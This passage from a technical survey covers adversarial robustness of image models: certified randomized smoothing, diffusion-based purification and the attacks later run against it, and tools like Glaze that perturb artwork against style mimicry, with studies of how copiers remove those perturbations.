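Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, the radius is 0.64. An attacker who perturbs the photograph by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the base classifiers that call 90% of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Only the noise along that one direction then matters, so the share of votes for "cat" is still at least

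$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

This is 75% for a perturbation of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64.

The guarantee holds for every base classifier, including networks far too large for other methods of proof. No radius larger than $R$ can be guaranteed from $p$ alone. For any perturbation larger than $R$, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the same share of votes but whose smoothed answer changes under that perturbation.

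Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p$ with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the bound is only 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

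More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. These were the best results on ImageNet at each radius:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

### Why the guarantee is weak in the $\ell_\infty$ norm

A radius of 0.64 is more than the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but it is small in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Changing all 3,072 values by $r$ gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of $r\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55r$, so a radius of 0.64 covers changes of only about 3/255 per value.

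The radius must be 1.74 to cover the usual 8/255. With σ at 0.5, the base classifier would have to give the same answer for about 99.975% of the noisy copies. Raising σ to 1 would lower this to 96%, but the noise's standard deviation would then equal the whole range of colour values.

With σ at 0.5, the noise typically has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 28, which is 43 times the guaranteed radius. The radius is so much smaller because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 in each, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into a single direction.

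Other kinds of noise don't solve this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent for each of $d$ values and has the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. If the two most common classes have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $p_1$ is at least one half, the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that these shares can guarantee is at most

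$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

With σ at 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, this limit is about 5/255 on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise already guarantees 3/255, so no other noise of this type could double the radius. Noise spread evenly over an interval, with the same standard deviation, could guarantee at most 0.14/255.

The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the values in the image and compares the total with a threshold. The noise changes the total by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or about 28 in this example. An attacker who raises every value by 8/255 raises the total by 96. For the noise to match the attacker's change as $d$ grows, σ would have to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

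For larger versions of the same picture, σ can grow that fast. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images stay recognisable under more noise. If an image is twice as wide and twice as high, averaging each 2-by-2 block halves the noise, so σ can double. The square root of the number of values also doubles, so the $\ell_\infty$ guarantee can stay the same but doesn't improve.

Kumar and colleagues note that the $\ell_2$ guarantee from Gaussian noise does not depend on the dimension. A theorem from 2021 is consistent with this, although its bound includes a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$. According to *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), the theorem limits the $\ell_2$ radius to less than $5/\sqrt{d}$ times a typical length of the noise. Gaussian noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the square roots cancel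 and the bound is about $5\sigma$ in any dimension. The radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise has to stay the same as images get larger.

Methods that use different noise for different images or directions also face the dimension limit, according to *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023). That paper instead proposes discarding directions in which the data hardly vary, then adding noise in the resulting lower-dimensional space. This could help because an attacker can exploit the discarded directions even when they contain little of the image.

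### Removing the noise before the vote

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues instead put a pretrained diffusion model in front of the classifier. The diffusion model estimates the original image from each noisy copy in a single step, the classifier labels each estimate, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any base classifier, and the diffusion model and classifier together count as one.

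The denoiser's output differs from a real photograph, and the difference grows with the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used adversarial training to help the classifier cope with the worst of these errors. They started from random noise, changed it in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained the classifier on the result.

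They compared certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the same 110-layer network as the classifier for every method:

| Method | $\ell_2$ radius 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier (SmoothAdv, 2019) | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, with a classifier trained on denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
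| Diffusion denoiser, with a classifier trained on worst-case noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

At every radius, the best method includes some form of adversarial training. At a radius of 0.5, the best certified accuracy is 63.4%, while the best adversarially trained network in the public ranking scores 87.3% under attack. Some of this gap may come from the smaller network, and the true robust accuracy of a smoothed classifier may be higher than anyone can certify. A radius of 1.00 corresponds to 4.6/255 per colour value, so none of these figures covers the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget.

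On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0, 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0, compared with 49%, 37%, 19% and 12% for Cohen and colleagues. The newer results come from only 100 images, so they could easily be off by several points, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. Much of it probably comes from better pretrained models, since the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 87 million. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, even a radius of 3.0 covers changes of only about 2/255 to each value, half the usual ImageNet budget. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise concludes that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks, and that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

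### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

Purification drops the vote and the guarantee, and classifies a single cleaned image. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced. It works in three steps:

1. Add noise. Replace the input $x$ with $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and α is close to 1 when there is little noise.
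2. Remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model. Each of its many small steps also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure ran a tenth of the full noising process. With a standard noise schedule, α is then about 0.9, and the noise on each colour value is about five times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. This noise is meant to drown out the perturbation but leave the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues proved that the distribution of attacked images gets closer to that of unaltered ones as noise increases, but too much noise would also erase the object. *NADD* (2026) illustrates the risk with a noisy point that started in one cluster and ends up in another after denoising. A cleaned image can therefore look natural but show the wrong class.

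On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had a reported clean accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy of 70.64% at 8/255, compared with a robust accuracy of 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. DiffPure also seemed to resist kinds of attack not used in adversarial training. In another comparison, a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations scored 49.0% against those, 19.2% against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 1 and 4.8% against small distortions of shape. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks.

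One of the paper's own experiments gave reason for doubt. When Nie and colleagues removed the noise with a method that adds no fresh randomness, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness strengthens the defence, but it could also have weakened their attack.

### Later tests of DiffPure

Stronger tests brought the score down a long way. All of these are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though the diffusion models and test images vary somewhat:

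| Test | What the attacker did | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, with gradients from a numerical approximation | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack, with better gradients | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, with better gradients averaged over random draws | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | PGD, with full gradients averaged over random draws | 45.83% |
| Liu and Wei, 2025 | PGD, knowing the random draws | 23.7% |

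Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found similar problems in other purifiers. The accuracy of GDMP fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. Against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5, however, DiffPure kept an accuracy of 79.45%, close to what Nie and colleagues had reported.

*ADBM* (2024) used full gradients and reached almost the same figure as Lee and Kim. This agreement makes about 46% a more credible estimate of the score against an attacker who doesn't know the random draws. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored about the same in 2017, and today's best score is far higher, at 75%.

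Habibi and colleagues still compared their randomised network with the old DiffPure score of 71.29%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledged that AutoAttack overstates the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but used a version of it with full gradients to make its results comparable with those of adversarial training.

### Long computations hide the gradient

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The usual way to compute it requires storing the result of every step between the input and the answer. DiffPure runs a large network many times in a row, so memory use grows with the number of denoising steps and quickly becomes impractical. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that gradients tend to vanish or explode over so many steps.

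Testers therefore used shortcuts, commonly BPDA, which runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient, often one that returns its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works well for purifiers that blur or compress an image, because they change it little. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even images that haven't been attacked, so the gradient points the wrong way. Nie and colleagues instead computed gradients by solving a second equation backwards, which is exact in theory but accumulates numerical errors in practice. When Lee and Kim instead computed gradients directly through a process with fewer denoising steps, DiffPure's accuracy under otherwise similar attacks fell from 74.38% to 46.84%.

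Attacking such a system also takes a lot of computing, which limits how thoroughly anyone can do it. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one attack that used about 2,000 GPU hours and produced no useful gradients. A successful attack, which started from only 64 images, took two days on two data-centre GPUs. Tests of purifiers therefore tend to use few images. Nie and colleagues used 512, which leaves a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

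### Randomness makes the attacker aim at a moving target

DiffPure makes new random draws each time it cleans an image, so a perturbation that works for one set of draws may fail on the next. The attacker's standard remedy is to average the gradient over many draws. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured DiffPure's accuracy as 69.04% when the attack used one draw per step and 55.96% when it used ten.

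Averaging over draws helps an attack less than one might expect. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) compared the perturbations that work best for different sets of draws. Their average correlation was only 0.08, so each set has its own weak direction. The perturbation found by averaging had a correlation of 0.17 with the best one for a given set. When the attack and the test used the same draws, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, it fell to 16.8%.

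Liu and Wei treat the 23.7% as the real robustness and the rest as an effect of misleading gradients. That seems too harsh on a defender who makes fresh, secret random draws for every image. The attacker then has to choose a perturbation before the draws are made, and it has to work for most possible draws. An attack computed with known draws can't show whether such a perturbation exists. But the lower figure is the relevant one if the attacker learns the random number generator's seed, which Liu and colleagues point out can happen.

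Attackers can often try more than once, too. Suppose a random defence classifies a certain attacked image correctly 60% of the time. A test that submits the image once will record a success for the defence that often, but an attacker who submits it five times has a $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%, chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if the draws are independent. Wang, Fu and colleagues (*DiffHammer*, 2024) and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024) both criticise earlier tests for judging a defence by a single run. Wang and colleagues also argue that averaging over all draws can produce a poor compromise, and that an attacker does better by concentrating on the draws that are easiest to exploit.

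The defender could take a vote over many cleaned copies, which would make repeated attempts less useful. But voting would multiply an already large amount of computation, and it would give the attacker more consistent outputs to work against.

### What purification actually does

DiffPure usually doesn't restore the original image. In one of Liu and Wei's experiments, attacked CIFAR-10 images were at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 after it. Most of this change came from DiffPure's random draws. With the draws fixed, DiffPure moved all slightly different versions of an image in nearly the same direction and shrank the differences between them to about a quarter. This gives some real protection, because it also shrinks the attacker's perturbation.

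With the random draws fixed, adding more noise raised robust accuracy from 0.1% after 10 noising steps to 23.7% after 100 and 35.3% after 150. Accuracy can't keep rising, since the noise eventually hides what the picture shows.

The theorem that noise brings the distributions of attacked and unaltered images closer together doesn't rule out these failures, because it doesn't show that they are close enough at the amount of noise DiffPure uses. An attacker who knows about the purifier can also choose perturbations that survive it. Kassis and colleagues argue that gradient attacks do this by steering the diffusion model itself, so that it produces images the classifier gets wrong.

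### Which limits still apply

A purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, as is a smoothed network, because each turns an image into a label. Any limit on all classifiers therefore applies to both. If an attacker can turn a cat and a dog into the same picture, that picture doesn't determine which animal the purifier should restore, and random answers only change how the errors are divided between cats and dogs. The proposed ceiling based on Bayes error would also apply if its formula were sound.

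Concentration of measure also limits these defences, since the limits depend only on the data and the classifier's error rate. Adding noise can make the limits stricter by causing more ordinary errors.

Limits on learning apply to the whole system, including the purifier. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning algorithm, so training a purifier on the same examples can't avoid the limit. A model pretrained on other photographs can help, because it has learned from more examples. For the artificial tasks in which Bubeck and colleagues hid the robust evidence, finding a good purifier would be as hard as finding a robust classifier, because any efficient method for finding the purifier would also yield the classifier.

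Smoothing does not avoid the need for more parameters either. Cohen and colleagues note that applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a class's share of the votes gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, so more noise forces the classifier to be smoother. Under the assumptions of Bubeck and Sellke's law, a smooth model with too few parameters can't fit noisy training data well.

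Other limits come from adversarial training itself: robust overfitting, the computation needed to attack the network at every training step, and the predicted plateau near 90%. A defence that does no adversarial training need not share them, though it may have similar problems of its own. But the best versions of these defences often use adversarial training too. It improved the smoothed classifiers, and Liu and colleagues found that training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations consistently made purification more robust.

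Purification also seemed to offer protection against perturbations not seen in training. Early results on $\ell_2$ perturbations and shape distortions supported this, but they came from the same kind of test that had overstated DiffPure's robustness at 8/255. Kassis and colleagues later designed an attack that makes smooth changes across an image and limits how different the image looks, instead of using a fixed norm budget. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 0.0% against this attack on CIFAR-10. Two newer purifiers, including the one the paper proposes, did substantially better, but an attack designed for them might lower their scores too.

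## Protecting artwork from image generators with perturbations

Artists can protect a picture by perturbing it slightly before posting it online, so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing. This reverses the usual roles, because the person who perturbs the image has something to protect and the person training the model wants it to be robust. Even if adversarial training can't make models fully robust, that doesn't guarantee artists a lasting defence, mainly because the artist has to act first.

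Most of these tools try to prevent style mimicry, in which someone uses a text-to-image generator to imitate a particular artist. The imitator usually fine-tunes the generator, which means training it a little further on that artist's work. According to *Glaze*, as few as 20 pictures can be enough, and the training takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

### How Glaze alters a picture

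Glaze is the best-known protection tool. A team at the University of Chicago released it in March 2023, and artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June.

Generators such as Stable Diffusion don't learn directly from pixels. An encoder first compresses each image into a list of features. The generator learns to produce suitable features from a caption, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. Glaze changes the features that the encoder extracts, in four steps:

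1. Choose a target style. Glaze averages the features of the artist's pictures and compares the result with the averages for 1,119 candidate styles. It picks at random among styles that are further from the artist's than half of the candidates are, but leaves out the most distant quarter.
2. Repaint the picture. A style-transfer model produces a version in the target style with the same subject and composition. A realistic portrait might become a cubist one.
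3. Compute the perturbation. Glaze adjusts the original picture until its features are close to those of the repainted version, while limiting how much the picture visibly changes.
4. Post the altered picture in place of the original.

The third step solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_T)\|_2^2 + \alpha \max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta) - p,\; 0\big),$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x_T$ the repainted version, Φ the encoder and δ the perturbation. LPIPS is a measure of how different two images look to people, and $p$ is the limit on it, normally 0.05. A perturbation with an LPIPS of 0.04 incurs no penalty, while one of 0.07 incurs a penalty of 0.02α. The limit therefore applies to the visible change in the whole picture, not to each colour value separately.

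Glaze uses the repainted version as the target for its perturbation. Since the repainted version has the same subject as the original, the two differ mainly in style, so Glaze doesn't use its limited visible change to alter shapes or positions. Older tools that protect photographs of faces shift all the features together. When three existing tools were adapted to artwork with the same limit on visible change, artists rated the best of them successful only 41.0% of the time.

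A copier who fine-tunes a generator on the altered pictures typically captions each one with its subject and the artist's name. Because the encoder places the pictures near the target style, the generator learns to connect the artist's name with that style, or with a mixture of it and the artist's own. When someone asks for a new picture in the artist's style, the result doesn't match it.

The Glaze team asked artists to compare such imitations with the original work. For four current artists' work, the raters judged the protection successful or very successful 94.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the copier had unaltered pictures. Raters still judged it successful 87.2% of the time when only a quarter of the copier's training pictures were altered. More than 92% of the artists surveyed were willing to post pictures with this amount of visible change.

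### What other tools disrupt

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that Mist, another protection tool, also targets the encoder. Anti-DreamBooth instead targets the denoiser, the part of a diffusion model that predicts the noise to remove. Its developers wanted to prevent fake pictures of real people, but Hönig and colleagues found that it also hinders style mimicry.

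Nightshade, from the same team as Glaze, targets the training of large general-purpose models. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) describes it as corrupting the association between a concept in the text and its visual representation. An altered picture still appears to people to match its caption, but it has features that belong to something else.

| Tool | Misuse it targets | What the perturbation does |
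|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Imitating an artist's style | Makes the encoder's features resemble another style |
| Mist | Imitating an artist's style | Makes the encoder's features decode to a different-looking image |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Faking pictures of a person | Increases the denoiser's errors |
| PhotoGuard | Editing an image without permission | Shrinks the encoder's features towards zero |
| Nightshade | Training large models on images without consent | Breaks the link between words and what they depict |

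All five tools compute the perturbation using some existing model, which may not be the one the copier uses. According to the survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), PhotoGuard's developers warned early on that protection designed for one generator might not work against its future versions or against other types of generator.

### An argument for lasting protection

The limits of adversarial training suggest a simple argument that protective perturbations will last:

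1. Nobody can train a model to be fully robust to small perturbations.
2. Therefore, nobody can train an image generator to ignore the perturbations in protected artwork.
3. Therefore, the protection will keep working.

The Glaze paper comes closest to arguing that the limits of adversarial training make perturbations a lasting protection for artwork. It claims that robust training can weaken a perturbation's effect on a generator but can't remove it completely, and that the remaining effect is enough to spoil an imitation. It bases this claim on the nature of image generation and on an experiment, and cites no theorem about the limits of robustness. It also rejects the conclusion that the protection will last, warning that a future countermeasure could leave already protected art vulnerable.

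Some prominent critics of these tools agree that models remain hard to defend against perturbations. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. Three of them, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also wrote with Hönig that perturbations cannot reliably protect artists.

The first step describes current classifiers fairly, but the evidence doesn't rule out much better ones. The argument would fail even if the first step were true.

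### Why it matters who moves first

Tests of adversarial training let the attacker choose a perturbation after the model is finished, with full knowledge of it, but an artist has to choose one before knowing which model the copier will use, how they will fine-tune it or what they will do to the picture beforehand.

A standard inequality from game theory shows how much this matters. Let $L(m, \delta)$ be the copier's loss, a measure of how bad the imitations are when the copier uses method $m$ on artwork with perturbation δ. The method includes any cleaning of the picture as well as the training. Then

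$$\max_\delta \min_m L(m, \delta) \;\le\; \min_m \max_\delta L(m, \delta).$$

On the right-hand side, the copier commits to a method first and the artist responds with the worst perturbation for it, as in adversarial training. On the left-hand side, the artist commits to a perturbation first and the copier responds with the best method against it. The left-hand side could be zero even if a theorem shows that the right-hand side must be large.

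Suppose there are two protection tools and two ways of cleaning a picture, and each cleaning method completely defeats a different tool but does nothing against the other. If the copier has to choose first, the artist can pick the tool that survives. If the artist has to choose first, the copier can win without knowing which tool the artist used, by trying both methods and keeping the better result.

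Hönig and colleagues argue that this disadvantage is inherent to protective perturbations. Once someone has downloaded a picture, the artist can't change the perturbation in that copy. The artist can post a better-protected version later, but the old one may remain in an internet archive or a training set.

If perturbations could turn pictures in two different styles into the same picture, no method could tell which style the artist had used, even if the copier chose the method after seeing the protected picture. But a protected picture still has to look right to the artist's customers, and if people can see the style, the information needed to imitate it is still there. Practical methods might be unable to extract it, but the known proofs that robust evidence can be computationally hard to find use artificial tasks that people couldn't do by looking.

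Fawkes and LowKey, two earlier tools, alter photographs of a person so that a facial recognition system trained on them will later fail to identify that person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2021 that such tools can't protect people, and Hönig and colleagues draw on their reasoning. According to *Glaze*, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues added altered photographs with the correct names to the training data, and the resulting systems could recognise people despite the perturbations. A company could also keep the photographs it has and wait for better recognition models.

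Robust training defeated the protection against facial recognition, even though facial recognition is a classification task and the theorems about robust classifiers should therefore be more relevant to it than to image generators. The recognition system only had to withstand the kind of perturbation that a particular tool had already put into the photographs, not every perturbation within a budget.

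Artists also know less about their opponent than the attackers in robustness tests do. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that protective perturbations can be highly effective on the models used to compute them but often work poorly on models with a different architecture. In the Glaze team's own test, artists still rated the protection successful more than 90% of the time when it was computed with a different encoder from the copier's. That test used only three encoders, so it is weak evidence about generators built in other ways.

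### Training a generator to ignore Glaze

The Glaze team tested whether the method that worked in facial recognition would also work for artwork. They assumed that a copier had full access to Glaze and used it to alter many paintings from a public collection. The copier then trained the encoder to extract the same features from each altered painting as from the original, and retrained the rest of the generator to work with the new encoder. Finally, the copier fine-tuned the generator on protected work by each of 13 artists.

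The copier prepared the altered paintings with the existing tool, whereas adversarial training proper computes new perturbations against the current model at every step. Using fixed perturbations makes the copier's task easier, but the simplification is realistic because the perturbations in published artwork can't change in response to the new encoder either.

Robust training reduced the influence of Glaze's target style on the imitations, but it also made them look much worse, and more than 88.7% of artists' ratings still called the protection successful. That share fell at first, then rose again with further training as image quality got worse. Training a new encoder to keep the original features, so that the rest of the generator would not need retraining, did not defeat Glaze either.

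*Glaze* attributes the difference from facial recognition to the kind of output each model produces. Suppose a perturbation shifts a picture from the artist's style, at 0, to the target style, at 1, and robust training reduces this shift to 0.2. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 would now give the correct answer. A generator has no such boundary, so its pictures would still be one-fifth in the wrong style, and even that small amount may make the imitation unusable.

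This is a better argument than one based on theorems about classifiers, but it doesn't show that protection will last, because it gives no minimum size for the remaining shift. If better training reduced the shift to 0.02, most buyers might not notice it.

The 88.7% figure is also weaker evidence of a limit than it appears. The ratings counted any poor-quality imitation as successful protection, whatever had made it poor. Much of the loss in quality came from changing the encoder's features, which meant retraining a generator built around the old ones. Stable Diffusion's original training took the equivalent of more than 277 months on a single data-centre GPU. A copier with more computing power or a better method might recover more of the lost quality.

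The same paper notes that generators are harder to perturb than classifiers. A generator has to reconstruct a picture, so its features must keep information about objects, positions and colours as well as style. Shifting them therefore takes a larger perturbation than shifting a classifier's features by the same amount. Evidence that classifiers are fragile doesn't automatically apply to generators.

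A copier can remove the perturbation from the pictures before training, so they don't need a robust generator.

### A user study of robust mimicry

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against copiers who try to remove the protection. They used four countermeasures:

- adding random noise to the pictures;
- purification with a diffusion model, as in DiffPure;
- noisy upscaling, another form of purification;
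- a more complex method based on IMPRESS, an earlier purifier designed to defeat Glaze.

They also included a copier who used no countermeasure, which made 15 combinations with the three tools. For each combination, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists and then generated images for ten prompts. Five of the artists were historical and five were contemporary.

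Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared each image with one from a generator fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. Five people judged each pair, answering separate questions about which image looked better and which better matched the artist's style. The success rate is the share of answers that favoured the image made from protected work. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero means it worked almost perfectly.

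Against noisy upscaling, the median success rate across artists was above 40% for every tool. The rate was about the same for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). This matters because a generator may have already learned a famous painter's style in its original training. The method based on IMPRESS was more complicated but had no significant advantage.

Glaze often failed even when the copier did nothing to remove it. In tests by Hönig and colleagues, imitations trained on protected work beat those trained on unprotected work about 30% of the time. The researchers calculated that the original Glaze results implied a rate of at most 10%. In that study, imitation had failed for 4% of unprotected work and succeeded for 6% of protected work, so there were few cases in which the protected version could have won. They attribute the difference to the fine-tuning software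 and settings, which an artist cannot control. They used a popular public script that they had not designed to defeat Glaze, while the original study used the Glaze team's own.

A copier can also try all four countermeasures and keep the best result for each prompt. Hönig and colleagues simulated this by having people choose the best result, and for most artists the chosen imitations were at least as good as those made from unprotected work. This comparison favours the copier because the unprotected version got only one attempt. If all five images were equally good on average, the best of the four would beat the unprotected one about 80% of the time. A rate near 50% therefore means that the perturbation still had some effect, although that might not matter to a copier with four usable attempts.

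Choosing among many images seems to help much less when the copier hasn't removed the perturbation. The Glaze team generated 100 images for each prompt from different random starting points and used an automated test to check whether any were in the artist's genre. The test found at least one only 4.3% of the time. In those cases, artists still rated the imitation a failure more than 94% of the time.

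The two studies disagree partly because they asked different people. The Glaze team asked artists, who may notice flaws that other people miss. Hönig and colleagues also wanted to ask artists, but most of those they approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. They argue that non-artists' opinions also matter, because customers may not be experts. Their results do not show whether an expert could tell the imitations apart, and ten artists are too few for a precise estimate of how often protection fails.

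Purification is more effective here than it was for classifiers, which DiffPure protected poorly from attackers who knew about it, because an artist would have to anticipate the copier's purifier before posting the picture. Mist's developers reported that its protection survived DiffPure, but Hönig and colleagues found that a newer diffusion model made purification considerably more effective.

### The Glaze team's replies

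According to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team had already criticised the study that introduced IMPRESS for relying on automated measures instead of asking people, and had objected that IMPRESS worked poorly for contemporary artists. Both objections were reasonable, and Hönig and colleagues ran their user study partly to address them.

The Glaze team, which had received the results in advance, tested noisy upscaling and confirmed that it removed much of the protection from version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They said the method also destroys details of the artist's style, because it replaces many pixels with a model's guesses. They found the damage worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast art, while smooth styles with flat colours were more vulnerable to copying. They had first used their own version of the method, and later acknowledged that the original code produced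 better images.

Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which is more resistant to noisy upscaling. Hönig and colleagues note that the update doesn't protect pictures that artists had already posted using earlier versions. The current version on the Glaze home page is 2.2, which adds support for newer graphics cards.

The two groups agree that no version will provide permanent protection. The Glaze website calls the tool "not a permanent solution" and cites Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on how hard it is to protect against future methods. It also warns that Glaze has little or no effect on styles already in a generator's original training data, such as Van Gogh's or popular kinds of anime.

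Researchers disagree about whether temporary protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It argues that artists understand the risks and will apply updated versions to their pictures. However, an updated spam filter can block future messages, while an updated version of Glaze can't protect a picture that someone has already saved.

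Hönig and colleagues worry that the tools give artists a false sense of security and encourage them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The perturbations also make the pictures look slightly worse. How much an artist stands to lose depends on whether they would post without protection. An artist who would post anyway loses only a little image quality by using Glaze and makes some copiers' work harder, but one who puts work back online because of Glaze takes on a risk that the tool may not remove. In the survey reported in *Glaze*, over 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had reduced or removed it because of AI mimicry, or expected to.

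### Countermeasures that learn from the tools

Anyone who can run a protection tool can use it to generate examples of its perturbations. The Glaze team has kept its code private to make adaptive attacks harder, but someone trying to copy an artist's work can learn a lot from the tool's output alone.

Kim and Woo (2024), in *GLEAN*, trained a small network to recognise and subtract Glaze's perturbations, using examples that included pictures protected with Glaze 2.1. Twenty volunteers then compared imitations of three historical artists. On average, they preferred the imitation based on original work 45% of the time, on cleaned work 40% and on protected work 15%. The test was small and used only famous artists, whom Glaze protects least well. Kim and Woo also found that the network sometimes removed brushwork or wrinkles as if they were part of the perturbation.

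*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same general idea to several tools. Its system detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and flagged no unaltered ones. It could also remove the perturbations from pictures protected by Nightshade or Glaze, and a single model could recognise perturbations from different tools.

In 2023, the Glaze team tested a general method for detecting unusual pictures. It found fewer than 53% of the protected pictures, and more than a third of the pictures it flagged were unaltered. This result isn't directly comparable with that of the detector trained on a tool's own output, because the two tests involved different tools, but the trained detector has an obvious advantage.

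If a developer detects and discards every protected picture, artists who don't want their work used for training get what they wanted. But if the developer removes the perturbations and trains on the pictures anyway, the tool has achieved nothing. Detection also weakens Nightshade, which relies on altered pictures getting into the training data unnoticed to damage a large model.

### General-purpose image models

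By 2026, people copying protected artwork no longer needed a specialised countermeasure. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used ordinary image-editing models to remove protective perturbations. Across eight case studies, this worked against six kinds of protection, including tools against style mimicry and face manipulation, and watermarks that show where an image came from. The general-purpose models did better than the specialised countermeasure in all four studies that included one. In one of these, a user study of Mist, they outperformed LightShed.

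More capable models removed perturbations more effectively. A model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like tends to leave out small details that rarely appear in them. Protection may therefore weaken over time even if nobody tries to defeat it, because companies have other reasons to improve image editing.

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design protection that would survive their own attack. For two tools, they included the image-editing model when calculating the perturbations, much as an adaptive attacker would include a purifier. The same model could still easily remove the perturbations. These failures are stronger evidence against the tools than another successful attack on an existing version would be, because the defender knew exactly which model the copier would use. But two failed attempts don't prove that such protection is impossible.

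They see more promise in perturbations that vary gradually across a picture, because image-editing models are less likely to remove them as noise. VINE, a watermark that works this way, resisted their attack better, but a much simpler change to the image destroyed it. Gradual changes could also be easier for people to see, especially in areas of flat colour.

### Choosing protection for each picture

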